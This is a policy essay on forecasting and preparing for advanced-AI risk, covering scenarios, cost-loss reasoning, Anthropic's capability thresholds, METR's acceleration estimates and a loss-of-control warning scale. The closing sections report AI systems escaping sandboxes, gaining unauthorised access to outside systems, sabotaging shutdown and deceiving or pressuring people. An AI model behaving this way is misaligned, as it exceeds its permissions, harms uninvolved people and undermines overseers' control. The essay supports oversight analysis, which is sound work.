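The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a different purpose from *AI 2027*. It is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. The report makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

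The minister in the port example faced a similar choice, but she knew that technicians would probably unlock the phone by the next day. Nobody can tell her when decisive evidence about AI will arrive. The review therefore recommends contingency planning across several scenarios, and it takes four from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, set them out in full:

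| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computer chips' power about every two years |
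| Progress accelerates | Most or all mental work, as well as people or better | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Officials comparing the last two scenarios should know that the difference between them depends heavily on a small assumption. In recent years, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. Hobbs and colleagues keep this doubling time constant in "continues" and make each doubling take 10% less time than the one before in "accelerates". Over 56 months, a constant doubling time gives 8 doublings and multiplies the task length by 256, while the shrinking doubling time gives about 15 doublings and multiplies it by roughly 33,000.

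Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios because they consider the future too uncertain. The nine experts they interviewed all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, but their expectations for 2030 fitted the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. This gives a rough ranking by likelihood, which would help a minister with a limited budget. The international review's summary of the scenarios leaves this ranking out.

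She also shouldn't treat the two documents as independent. Seven of the nine experts are the chair or senior advisers of the international review, so the agreement between the review and the OECD that all four scenarios are plausible partly reflects the views of the same people.

Some of the scenarios are also more out of date than others. Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025, and "stalls" describes a plateau at about that level. AI has clearly improved since then. Progress could still stop at a higher level before 2030, but a government that gave the original version a quarter of its planning effort today would be wasting much of it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, offers five scenarios in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, but none in which it has stalled completely. The choice of which paths to include reflects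 an unstated judgement about likelihood.

### Numbers for progress and words for danger

The review gives probabilities for one question. Forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rises to 18% if AI systems outperform human researchers on projects that take a month. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts started at 20%. If so, that result has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, so an official knows what to watch for and roughly how much it should change her estimate.

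The review gives no figures for the likelihood of loss of control, saying only that some experts find it implausible and others think it likely enough to merit attention. It states more firmly that the systems it examined lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. A range of published estimates, with the reasons for the highest and lowest, would have been more useful to a minister.

The OECD scenarios describe what AI can do but not what goes wrong, so they don't fill this gap. An official can add what goes wrong by using the review's account of deployment, which lists three things that affect the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. She might take the "continues" scenario and suppose that a company lets an AI system run a cloud-computing service and create new accounts. Without needing a probability, her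 staff can then work out who would notice if the system began copying itself and who could legally cut it off.

### Planning as defence ministries do

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, defends this way of working. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. RAND has good reason to distrust exact dates. In the large survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace led, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds much the same.

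RAND advises governments to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". It thinks they should plan for the early arrival of AGI as American defence planners plan for a war over Taiwan. Those planners disagree about how likely the war is, but they prepare for it anyway. They look for contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding, especially those for which the country is badly prepared. RAND also thinks governments should reassess their plans when agreed signs appear, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks.

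The analogy with planning for a conflict over Taiwan is partly sound. Plans take time to write, and if ministers wait for AI experts to agree, the plan may come too late to be useful. But calling a scenario "plausible" is itself a judgement about its probability. Planners leave out an alien invasion, for example, because they think it far too unlikely, even though it would be serious and demanding and no country is prepared for it. They also have much more evidence about Taiwan than about AI, since they can count ships and read what Chinese leaders say.

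Governments need a finer ranking of scenarios when they can't afford to prepare for all of them. Suppose a government has $100 million to spend, and it would cost $80 million to prepare for an AI system that escapes control and another $80 million to prepare for a pathogen designed with AI. If each preparation would avert an equally large loss, the government should prepare for the likelier danger. It needs to know which danger that is, but not the probability of either.

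In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) collect varied scenarios of AI crises, such as an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers, and ask which government capabilities each would require. They rated 13 of 65 capabilities in a small pilot. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the prioritisation rules they tried. If a full study found the same, a government could start building both capabilities before settling how likely each scenario was.

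The pilot also suggests that partial preparation may help little. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so one gap could make the whole response fail. These results are tentative, because at most two people rated each capability and they had to guess how well untested powers would work.

Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method isn't neutral, because if every scenario counts equally, whoever chooses the scenarios sets the weights. In their American example, 12 of the 15 national scenarios that the government once used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which tilted its list of required capabilities towards terrorism. Their own choices matter too, since they picked the most severe scenario when several fitted the same slot.

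Likelihood rankings can also go wrong. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country prepared for one. Covid-19 spread through people without symptoms, which planners had not anticipated. They had foreseen the broad danger but missed this important detail, so a better probability for influenza would not have helped them much.

RAND's advice works best for preparations that are cheap or useful in many scenarios, such as hiring government staff who can test AI systems. It works less well for measures that make sense only if AGI arrives soon. RAND recognises this difference and warns that talk of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Strict rules may also favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions people abandon because of them. Before adopting measures with these drawbacks, an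 official still has to ask how likely early AGI is.

### Asking underwriters to price a story

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose using scenarios to estimate probabilities. One team would write detailed accounts of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each was and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers would receive a summary. The teams would repeat the process so that they overlooked fewer dangers.

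The precedent for these scenarios comes from American terrorism insurance. A government programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb containing radioactive caesium-137 exploding on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions gave the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

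Detail was useful here because insurers can't estimate the damage without knowing where the cloud goes. The government asked them only for losses, which they could estimate from their records of buildings and employees, and not for the probability of the attack. The precedent therefore supports the easier half of the proposal, estimating the losses from a given scenario. The dispute over AI is mostly about how to estimate the scenario's probability.

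The simplest version of the mathematics adds up the losses from each catastrophe:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The model assumes that catastrophes arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that the size of each loss doesn't depend on the other losses or on the number of catastrophes. The expected yearly loss is the yearly rate multiplied by the average loss. If a type of accident happens once in 200 years on average and costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year.

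These assumptions suit car crashes better than AI. The rate will probably change as AI becomes more capable, and one disaster could make others more likely or lead governments to prevent them. Human extinction could happen only once, and no insurer would survive to pay claims. Carpenter and colleagues use a more general model later in the paper and allow risks to change over time. But underwriters would still have to supply the rate, and they have no more past cases of AI catastrophe to draw on than the forecasters Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

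Underwriters have a reason to be careful when they sell policies, since a bad price costs them money, but they lose nothing by being wrong if they only price scenarios for a government. Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the scenarios to be independent of the people who price them, which is sensible because writers tend to find their own scenarios convincing.

They also expect "thick" scenarios, rich in causes and possible countermeasures, to improve estimates and restrain excessive pessimism, but the conjunction fallacy suggests that detail could do the reverse. The effect probably depends on how the underwriters work. Those who estimate each step and multiply the probabilities will notice how many things have to happen, while those who read the story and write down a number may overestimate its probability, as the analysts at the 1982 conference did.

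Anyone who assigns a probability to a scenario must decide which events it covers. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner at a particular hour is practically zero, so the useful figure is the chance of any similar attack. An official who adds up these figures for several similar scenarios will count some attacks twice.

### Conditional questions and forecasts that change the future

RAND's other main recommendation is to ask how a policy would change the outcome. If a minister hears that a disaster has a 20% chance, she still doesn't know whether anything she does would help. The cost-loss rule earlier assumed that a precaution would avert the whole loss. If it only lowers the probability from p₀ to p₁, she should take it when

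(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Suppose two risks would each cause a $100 billion loss. A rule that lowers the first risk from 20% to 19% is worth up to $1 billion, while a rule that lowers the second from 2% to 0.5% is worth up to $1.5 billion. A policymaker should be willing to pay more for the second rule, even though it addresses the smaller risk.

Forecasters can easily misread conditional questions. A forecaster who is asked for the chance of catastrophe "if the United States pauses AI development" might give a higher figure than without a pause, because governments are most likely to pause after something frightening has happened. But a minister wants to know what the pause itself would do. The question should therefore hold everything else fixed, for example by describing the state of AI on a given date and then asking for two estimates, one with a pause and one without.

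Conditional questions also help with reflexivity, where a published forecast can alter what it predicts. RAND's example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. The industry came to use it as a target, and companies expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind. Forecasts of early AGI could similarly speed up AI development by attracting money and talented researchers, or they could lead governments to slow it down.

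*AI 2027* may have frightened some readers into wanting a slowdown and persuaded others that the United States must beat China. Its authors now state that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. In July 2026 the group published a plan to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. If governments adopted the delay, the dates in *AI 2027* would turn out wrong partly because people had taken them seriously, and critics would probably call the story a false alarm.

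Sometimes no single published number can be right. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts, and the minister will act only if the published forecast is above 10%. If the forecaster publishes 20%, she acts and the true chance falls to 5%. If the forecaster publishes 5%, she does nothing and the true chance is 20%. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both figures, "20% if you do nothing, 5% if you act", which are correct whatever the minister decides.

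## Capability thresholds that trigger action

An AI company can commit to having safeguard Y in place if one of its models can do X. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called this an "if-then commitment" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his main example, X was the ability to walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and Y was a set of controls that would stop customers from easily getting that help.

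AI companies were already making such commitments. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own thresholds, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these policies.

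An if-then commitment needs a threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, a safety margin to allow for errors in the test, and a response. Anthropic's two best-known decisions under its policy filled in these parts very differently:

| Part | Weapons, May 2025 | AI research, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | AI doubles the pace at which AI improves |
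| Test | Trials of the model before release | Trends in benchmark scores, other internal data and forecasts |
| Safety margin | Act unless the model is clearly below the threshold | Act if the company expects a doubling, even if it hasn't seen one |
| Response | Tighter controls on misuse and theft | Closer monitoring of research, more security work and public reports |

### The weapons threshold in May 2025

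When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added a stronger set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. It did so because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could give such help. Anthropic had committed to stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

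Suppose tests leave a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. A company will keep its old safeguards if it waits for proof of danger, but add new ones if it requires proof of safety. The cost-loss rule favors adding them if they cost less than a tenth of the loss they would prevent if the model had crossed. When Anthropic chose the words "sufficiently far below", it decided that a fairly small chance was enough reason to add safeguards, without having to publish a figure like 10%.

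According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also begun work on the safeguards early, when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. The safeguards made models harder to misuse for weapons and made the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force also required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the new model didn't need still stronger safeguards.

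This was a relatively easy case for a trigger because the threshold concerned a single model, Anthropic could test that model before anyone outside the company used it, and the response was ready.

### The research threshold in November 2026

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, governments and safety researchers have less time to respond to each. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of AI progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. For the second, automated research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to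 bring further acceleration.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and Zinner traces its position through three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

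In a document published a day earlier, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But an official who read only the document on the model would have got the wrong impression.

A good reason to let expectations set off a trigger is that an average of past progress lags behind a change in pace. Suppose the pace of progress doubles overnight, and a company tracks its average pace over the previous twelve months. After six months, the average will be only 1.5 times the old pace. It won't reach double until a full year has passed, by which time the company will have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

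The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check an expectation. The prospectus doesn't name the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when, and "expect" could mean a 51% chance or a 90% chance. An if-then commitment is supposed to spare people an argument about forecasts, but this one depends on a forecast.

### How fast was Anthropic moving?

METR, the testing group from the earlier forecasting study, had spent eleven weeks investigating this question at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which compare progress since October 2025 with the previous year and a half:

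| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Whether a best estimate of 1.9 sets off a trigger at 2 depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule uses the best estimate, the trigger doesn't fire. If Anthropic had to act unless it could show that it was well below the threshold, as with weapons in 2025, the trigger would fire easily, because the interval runs up to 2.8. If Anthropic could act only when it was nearly certain of a doubling, the trigger wouldn't fire, because the interval starts at 1.5.

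The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, an outsider could argue that one unusually good model had caused a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. A slow baseline period before October 2025 would also make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring a comparison with the fastest sustained progress the company had made without much help from AI.

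METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. These figures would not have triggered a policy that required AI to double the pace of progress by itself, but Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the acceleration.

"Doubling" needs a definition as well. An earlier version of the policy spoke of compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how different these are. (Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.)

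AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives these equal weight, so if computing power is fixed, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of the work, and tripling it takes nine times as much work. Under other reasonable assumptions, four times as much work could be enough. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten, since researchers make the easy discoveries first.

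Run in reverse, the same model implies that doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress on methods by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and total progress by a factor of only about 1.2. If "doubling" meant doubling researchers' productivity, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold much earlier. In informal polls, its staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), though METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

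METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys before. In its review of a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

### What outsiders could see

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97.

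An official who heard "less than 2" might have pictured 1.3. "About 2, and possibly more" would have been just as true and far more useful. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

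Most of the evidence behind the November findings is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

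Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the problem that the threshold is meant to catch. But a government could require companies to show the evidence only to officials or evaluators who must keep it confidential. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review, notes that companies may hesitate to share such data if their competitors don't, and suggests that governments help arrange the sharing.

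It is also unclear how much Anthropic's declaration changed. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and to use AI to look for threats from both staff and AI systems. Zinner reports that the policy recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. After announcing that it had met the threshold, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". In 2025, by contrast, anyone who knew that the threshold had been met also knew which safeguards would follow.

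### Have RAND's triggers fired?

RAND gives governments two example triggers: AI showing that it can complete multiweek software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If either occurs, planners who assume that advanced AI is a long way off should revise their assumptions.

On a literal reading, AI has met the software trigger, because it can already complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. But those tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and success on some of them doesn't mean that AI could reliably finish any three-week project a company gave it. RAND's summary doesn't specify a success rate or how messy the project should be.

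In this case an official should accept the generous reading, because the trigger only requires a review of the government's assumptions, which might occupy a few staff for a month. If the trigger required a pause in AI development, the official could reasonably insist on more reliable performance across many kinds of project.

The research trigger is harder to judge because "50% of AI research" could refer to several things, such as writing code, or deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results.

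Code output is an indirect measure of research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined what this implies about research speed. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means the other work also got faster, or each piece of code now gets less of it.

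People may also use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) separated speed (how long tasks take) from value (how much the results matter to the team). A researcher who runs ten minor experiments in the time of one has gained a lot of speed but perhaps very little value.

Most of METR's evidence from Anthropic is about AI helping people do research, and there are only early signs of AI working more independently on parts of model training. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.2 is not close to replacing the company's research staff. If the trigger means AI chooses, runs and interprets more than half of the research with little human help, the public evidence doesn't show that it has fired. If it means AI does part of the work in more than half of research projects, it almost certainly has fired.

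A government could avoid these arguments with a trigger like this one:

> An outside evaluator with access to a company's unreleased models checks whether the models' scores on an agreed set of tests are rising less than twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. If the evaluator cannot show this with 90% confidence, the company must inform the regulator within 14 days and keep full records of all automated research until the regulator completes a review.

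This trigger specifies what to measure, against which baseline, who measures it, what happens if the result is unclear, and who must do what by when. It doesn't require proof that AI caused the acceleration, because that is hard to establish and faster progress leaves less time to prepare whatever the cause. As a result, the trigger might fire because a company had bought more chips. The agreed tests would also need regular replacement, since RAND finds that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years.

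### The risk estimate inside a threshold

Someone still has to decide where to set each threshold, such as at "twice" rather than "three times", or at 90% rather than 60%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that company thresholds measure what a model can do, which is a source of risk rather than the risk itself. The harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they target and what else has to go right for them.

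Under the cost-loss rule, a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and would avert a $100 billion catastrophe becomes worthwhile when the yearly chance of that catastrophe reaches 0.05%. A company that requires the safeguard at one capability level but not at the level below is acting as if the chance passes 0.05% somewhere between them. If the company has never estimated that chance, it may have set the threshold at the wrong level.

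Murray and colleagues want to make the estimate explicit. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the danger, specifying the attacker, the target and the method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI's contribution, such as benchmark scores.
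5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total risk.

They have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks. In an invented example that uses their structure, criminals try to lock a company's files and demand a ransom. An attack succeeds if the criminals get into the network (50%), spread through it (40%) and lock the files (50%), so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. Suppose experts judge that a model with a certain benchmark score would raise the first figure to 60%. The overall chance would then be 12%.

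| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 12% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $400 million | $1.2 billion |

The model adds $800 million a year in expected damage. A $100 million safeguard that prevented half of that would be well worth requiring. In the table, the extra attempts alone double the damage, while the better chance of success adds only 20%. Limiting the number of attacks that criminals can automate would therefore help more than making each attack slightly harder.

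But the figures in the last column come from expert judgement. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, then discuss and revise their answers. A computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a range for the total. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as extra estimators, because few people know both AI and the relevant danger well.

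Errors can multiply along with the estimates. If each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true damage could be anywhere from $75 million to $19 billion. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will cancel out, but much more likely if all the experts share the same exaggerated view of what AI can do.

Murray and colleagues compare this with aviation, where US rules require failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers can test parts and draw on decades of flights. For cybercrime, people can at least check a prediction later. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and reported losses stay flat, something is wrong with the model. Murray and colleagues intend the method for loss of control too, but there are no past cases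 on which to base step 3's baseline. Breaking the danger into stages would still show experts where they disagree, though it wouldn't give them data about any stage.

### Can people agree on a trigger if they disagree about the odds?

Defenders of thresholds reply that a company and a regulator don't need to agree on how large the risk is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that people who can't agree on probabilities can still tell each other how they would respond to particular evidence.

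A sceptic has a reason to accept this bargain. Suppose a trigger would require a pause costing $5 billion. If the sceptic thinks it has a 1% chance of firing, the commitment has an expected cost of $50 million, which may be a reasonable price for reassuring everyone else. The expected cost rises to $1.5 billion for someone who puts the chance at 30%, but that person also thinks the pause is more likely to be needed.

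Sceptics and worried forecasters can agree on an action without agreeing on what would be best. A METR finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would persuade the typical sceptic in the earlier study to accept some cheap precautions, but the typical worried forecaster would want those precautions now, without waiting for the finding. A trigger is therefore a compromise for the worried forecaster, better than nothing only if it is met early enough.

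The agreement may also weaken as the threshold gets closer. A sceptical company faces an expected cost of $50 million when it signs up, but the full $5 billion once the evidence arrives. It then has a strong incentive to dispute the test or rewrite the policy. Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but by late 2026 its policy no longer made this a firm unilateral commitment, although competition from companies that had made no such promise is a respectable reason for the change.

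Vague thresholds make cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the danger.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their if-then plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A regulator could use the registry to spot gaps. For example, current company policies don't clearly cover a model that copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself further. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would have to be roughly as large as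 the savings from breaking an expensive promise to hold a company to it, so few companies are likely to volunteer.

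## An intelligence warning system applied to loss of control of AI

A threshold such as Anthropic's applies to one company, which also does most of the measuring. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a warning scale that covers the whole AI industry and that outsiders could apply to published evidence. The scale adapts the indicator lists used for military warning during the Cold War.

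The institute developed the scale in four closed meetings between April and October 2025 with people from AI companies, safety research groups, universities and policy organisations. It also interviewed researchers and ran two simulations of loss-of-control crises. The simulations suggested that policymakers and technical experts understood the danger very differently, and that monitoring lagged well behind what AI could do.

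The institute uses a probability to get its readers' attention, although indicator lists don't need one. It argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national priority, without claiming that the chance is 5%. This is a cost-loss argument that leaves out the costs. The 5% threshold is also strangely high. Britain considers a risk for its national assessment if the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, so a monitoring programme hardly needs 5% to justify it. An official who trusts the superforecasters' 0.38% might conclude that she can ignore the rest of the argument.

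### Seven indicators and six levels

The scale rests on seven indicators:

| Indicator | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Appears to follow its operators' aims while covertly pursuing others | In an experiment, a model rewrote its own instructions to protect its existing goals |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to mislead only the users who were easiest to influence |
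| Deception | Creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | GPT-4 told a worker it had a vision impairment, to get help with a test designed to keep out robots |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or money beyond its permissions | OpenAI agents entered another company's systems in 2026 |
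| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation | A game-playing agent ignored coins once researchers had moved them |
| Drift | Gradually loses safe behaviour after release | User ratings can reward persuasive answers over truthful ones |

According to the institute, all seven have already appeared in experiments, research or everyday use. Tkeshelashvili (2026), one of the institute's authors, made the more modest claim in *Something Mysterious Is Happening* that "some of them" had. This fits the evidence better, because the institute's February report describes eleven groups of cases and doesn't label any of them as unauthorised resource acquisition. The table's example of it comes from the following summer.

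The levels run from 0 to 5. "Production" here means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 (white, baseline) | No indications anywhere |
| 1 (green, low) | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (yellow, medium) | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3 (orange, high) | A consistent pattern across different production uses; two or more indicators in the same system or context; or indications that are becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
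| 4 (red, severe) | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 (black, emergency) | Control has broken down, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system has successfully pursued its own goals, with effects spreading through connected systems |

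When it published the scale, the institute took no position on which level the world had reached.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The first public rating came on 6 August 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three recent sets of incidents at Level 2.

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production database, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents were involved, looking for information about how OpenAI was grading them.

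Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the open internet. Across these runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In one case, a model published software that ran on fifteen computers owned by people uninvolved in the test. The model had noted in its written reasoning that this would be an attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

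On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents during its cybersecurity tests. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer noticed and refused.

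The known harm was small. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and the British testers found no evidence that their incidents had hurt anyone. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself. A similar intrusion into an organisation with weaker defences could easily have done more damage.

### Level 1, 2, 3 or 4?

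The institute justifies its rating by showing that the incidents meet the criteria for Level 2. They affected production systems, and they all involved the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. The institute doesn't explain why they fall short of Level 3.

On the published wording, the incidents seem to reach Level 3. The Level 3 criteria are joined by "and/or", so meeting any one of them should be enough. Level 3 requires only two indicators in the same system or context. The institute finds two in the Hugging Face case (unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation) and three in the most serious British case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation). The incidents also show a pattern across models from two companies. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models gave up at an obstacle in its test environment that newer ones got past, which looks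 like growing sophistication.

The British case might even qualify for Level 4, whose criteria include three or more indicators in a single case. That depends on whether meeting one criterion in the first Level 4 group is enough or all must be met. If all must be met, the case falls short, because such incidents were not widespread and there was no known harm.

The incidents could arguably be rated lower, at Level 1, because these AI systems were all being tested at the time. That rating is correct if "production" describes how people are using the AI, but not if it describes the computers that the AI reached.

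| How the official reads the criteria | Level |
|---|---|
| What matters is that the AI was under test | 1 |
| What matters is that isolated incidents reached production systems | 2 |
| Two indicators in one system are enough for "high" | 3 |
| Three indicators in one case are enough for "severe" | 4 |

The same facts can therefore support any of four of the six levels, a range nearly as wide as the one Kent's colleagues had in mind when they wrote "serious possibility".

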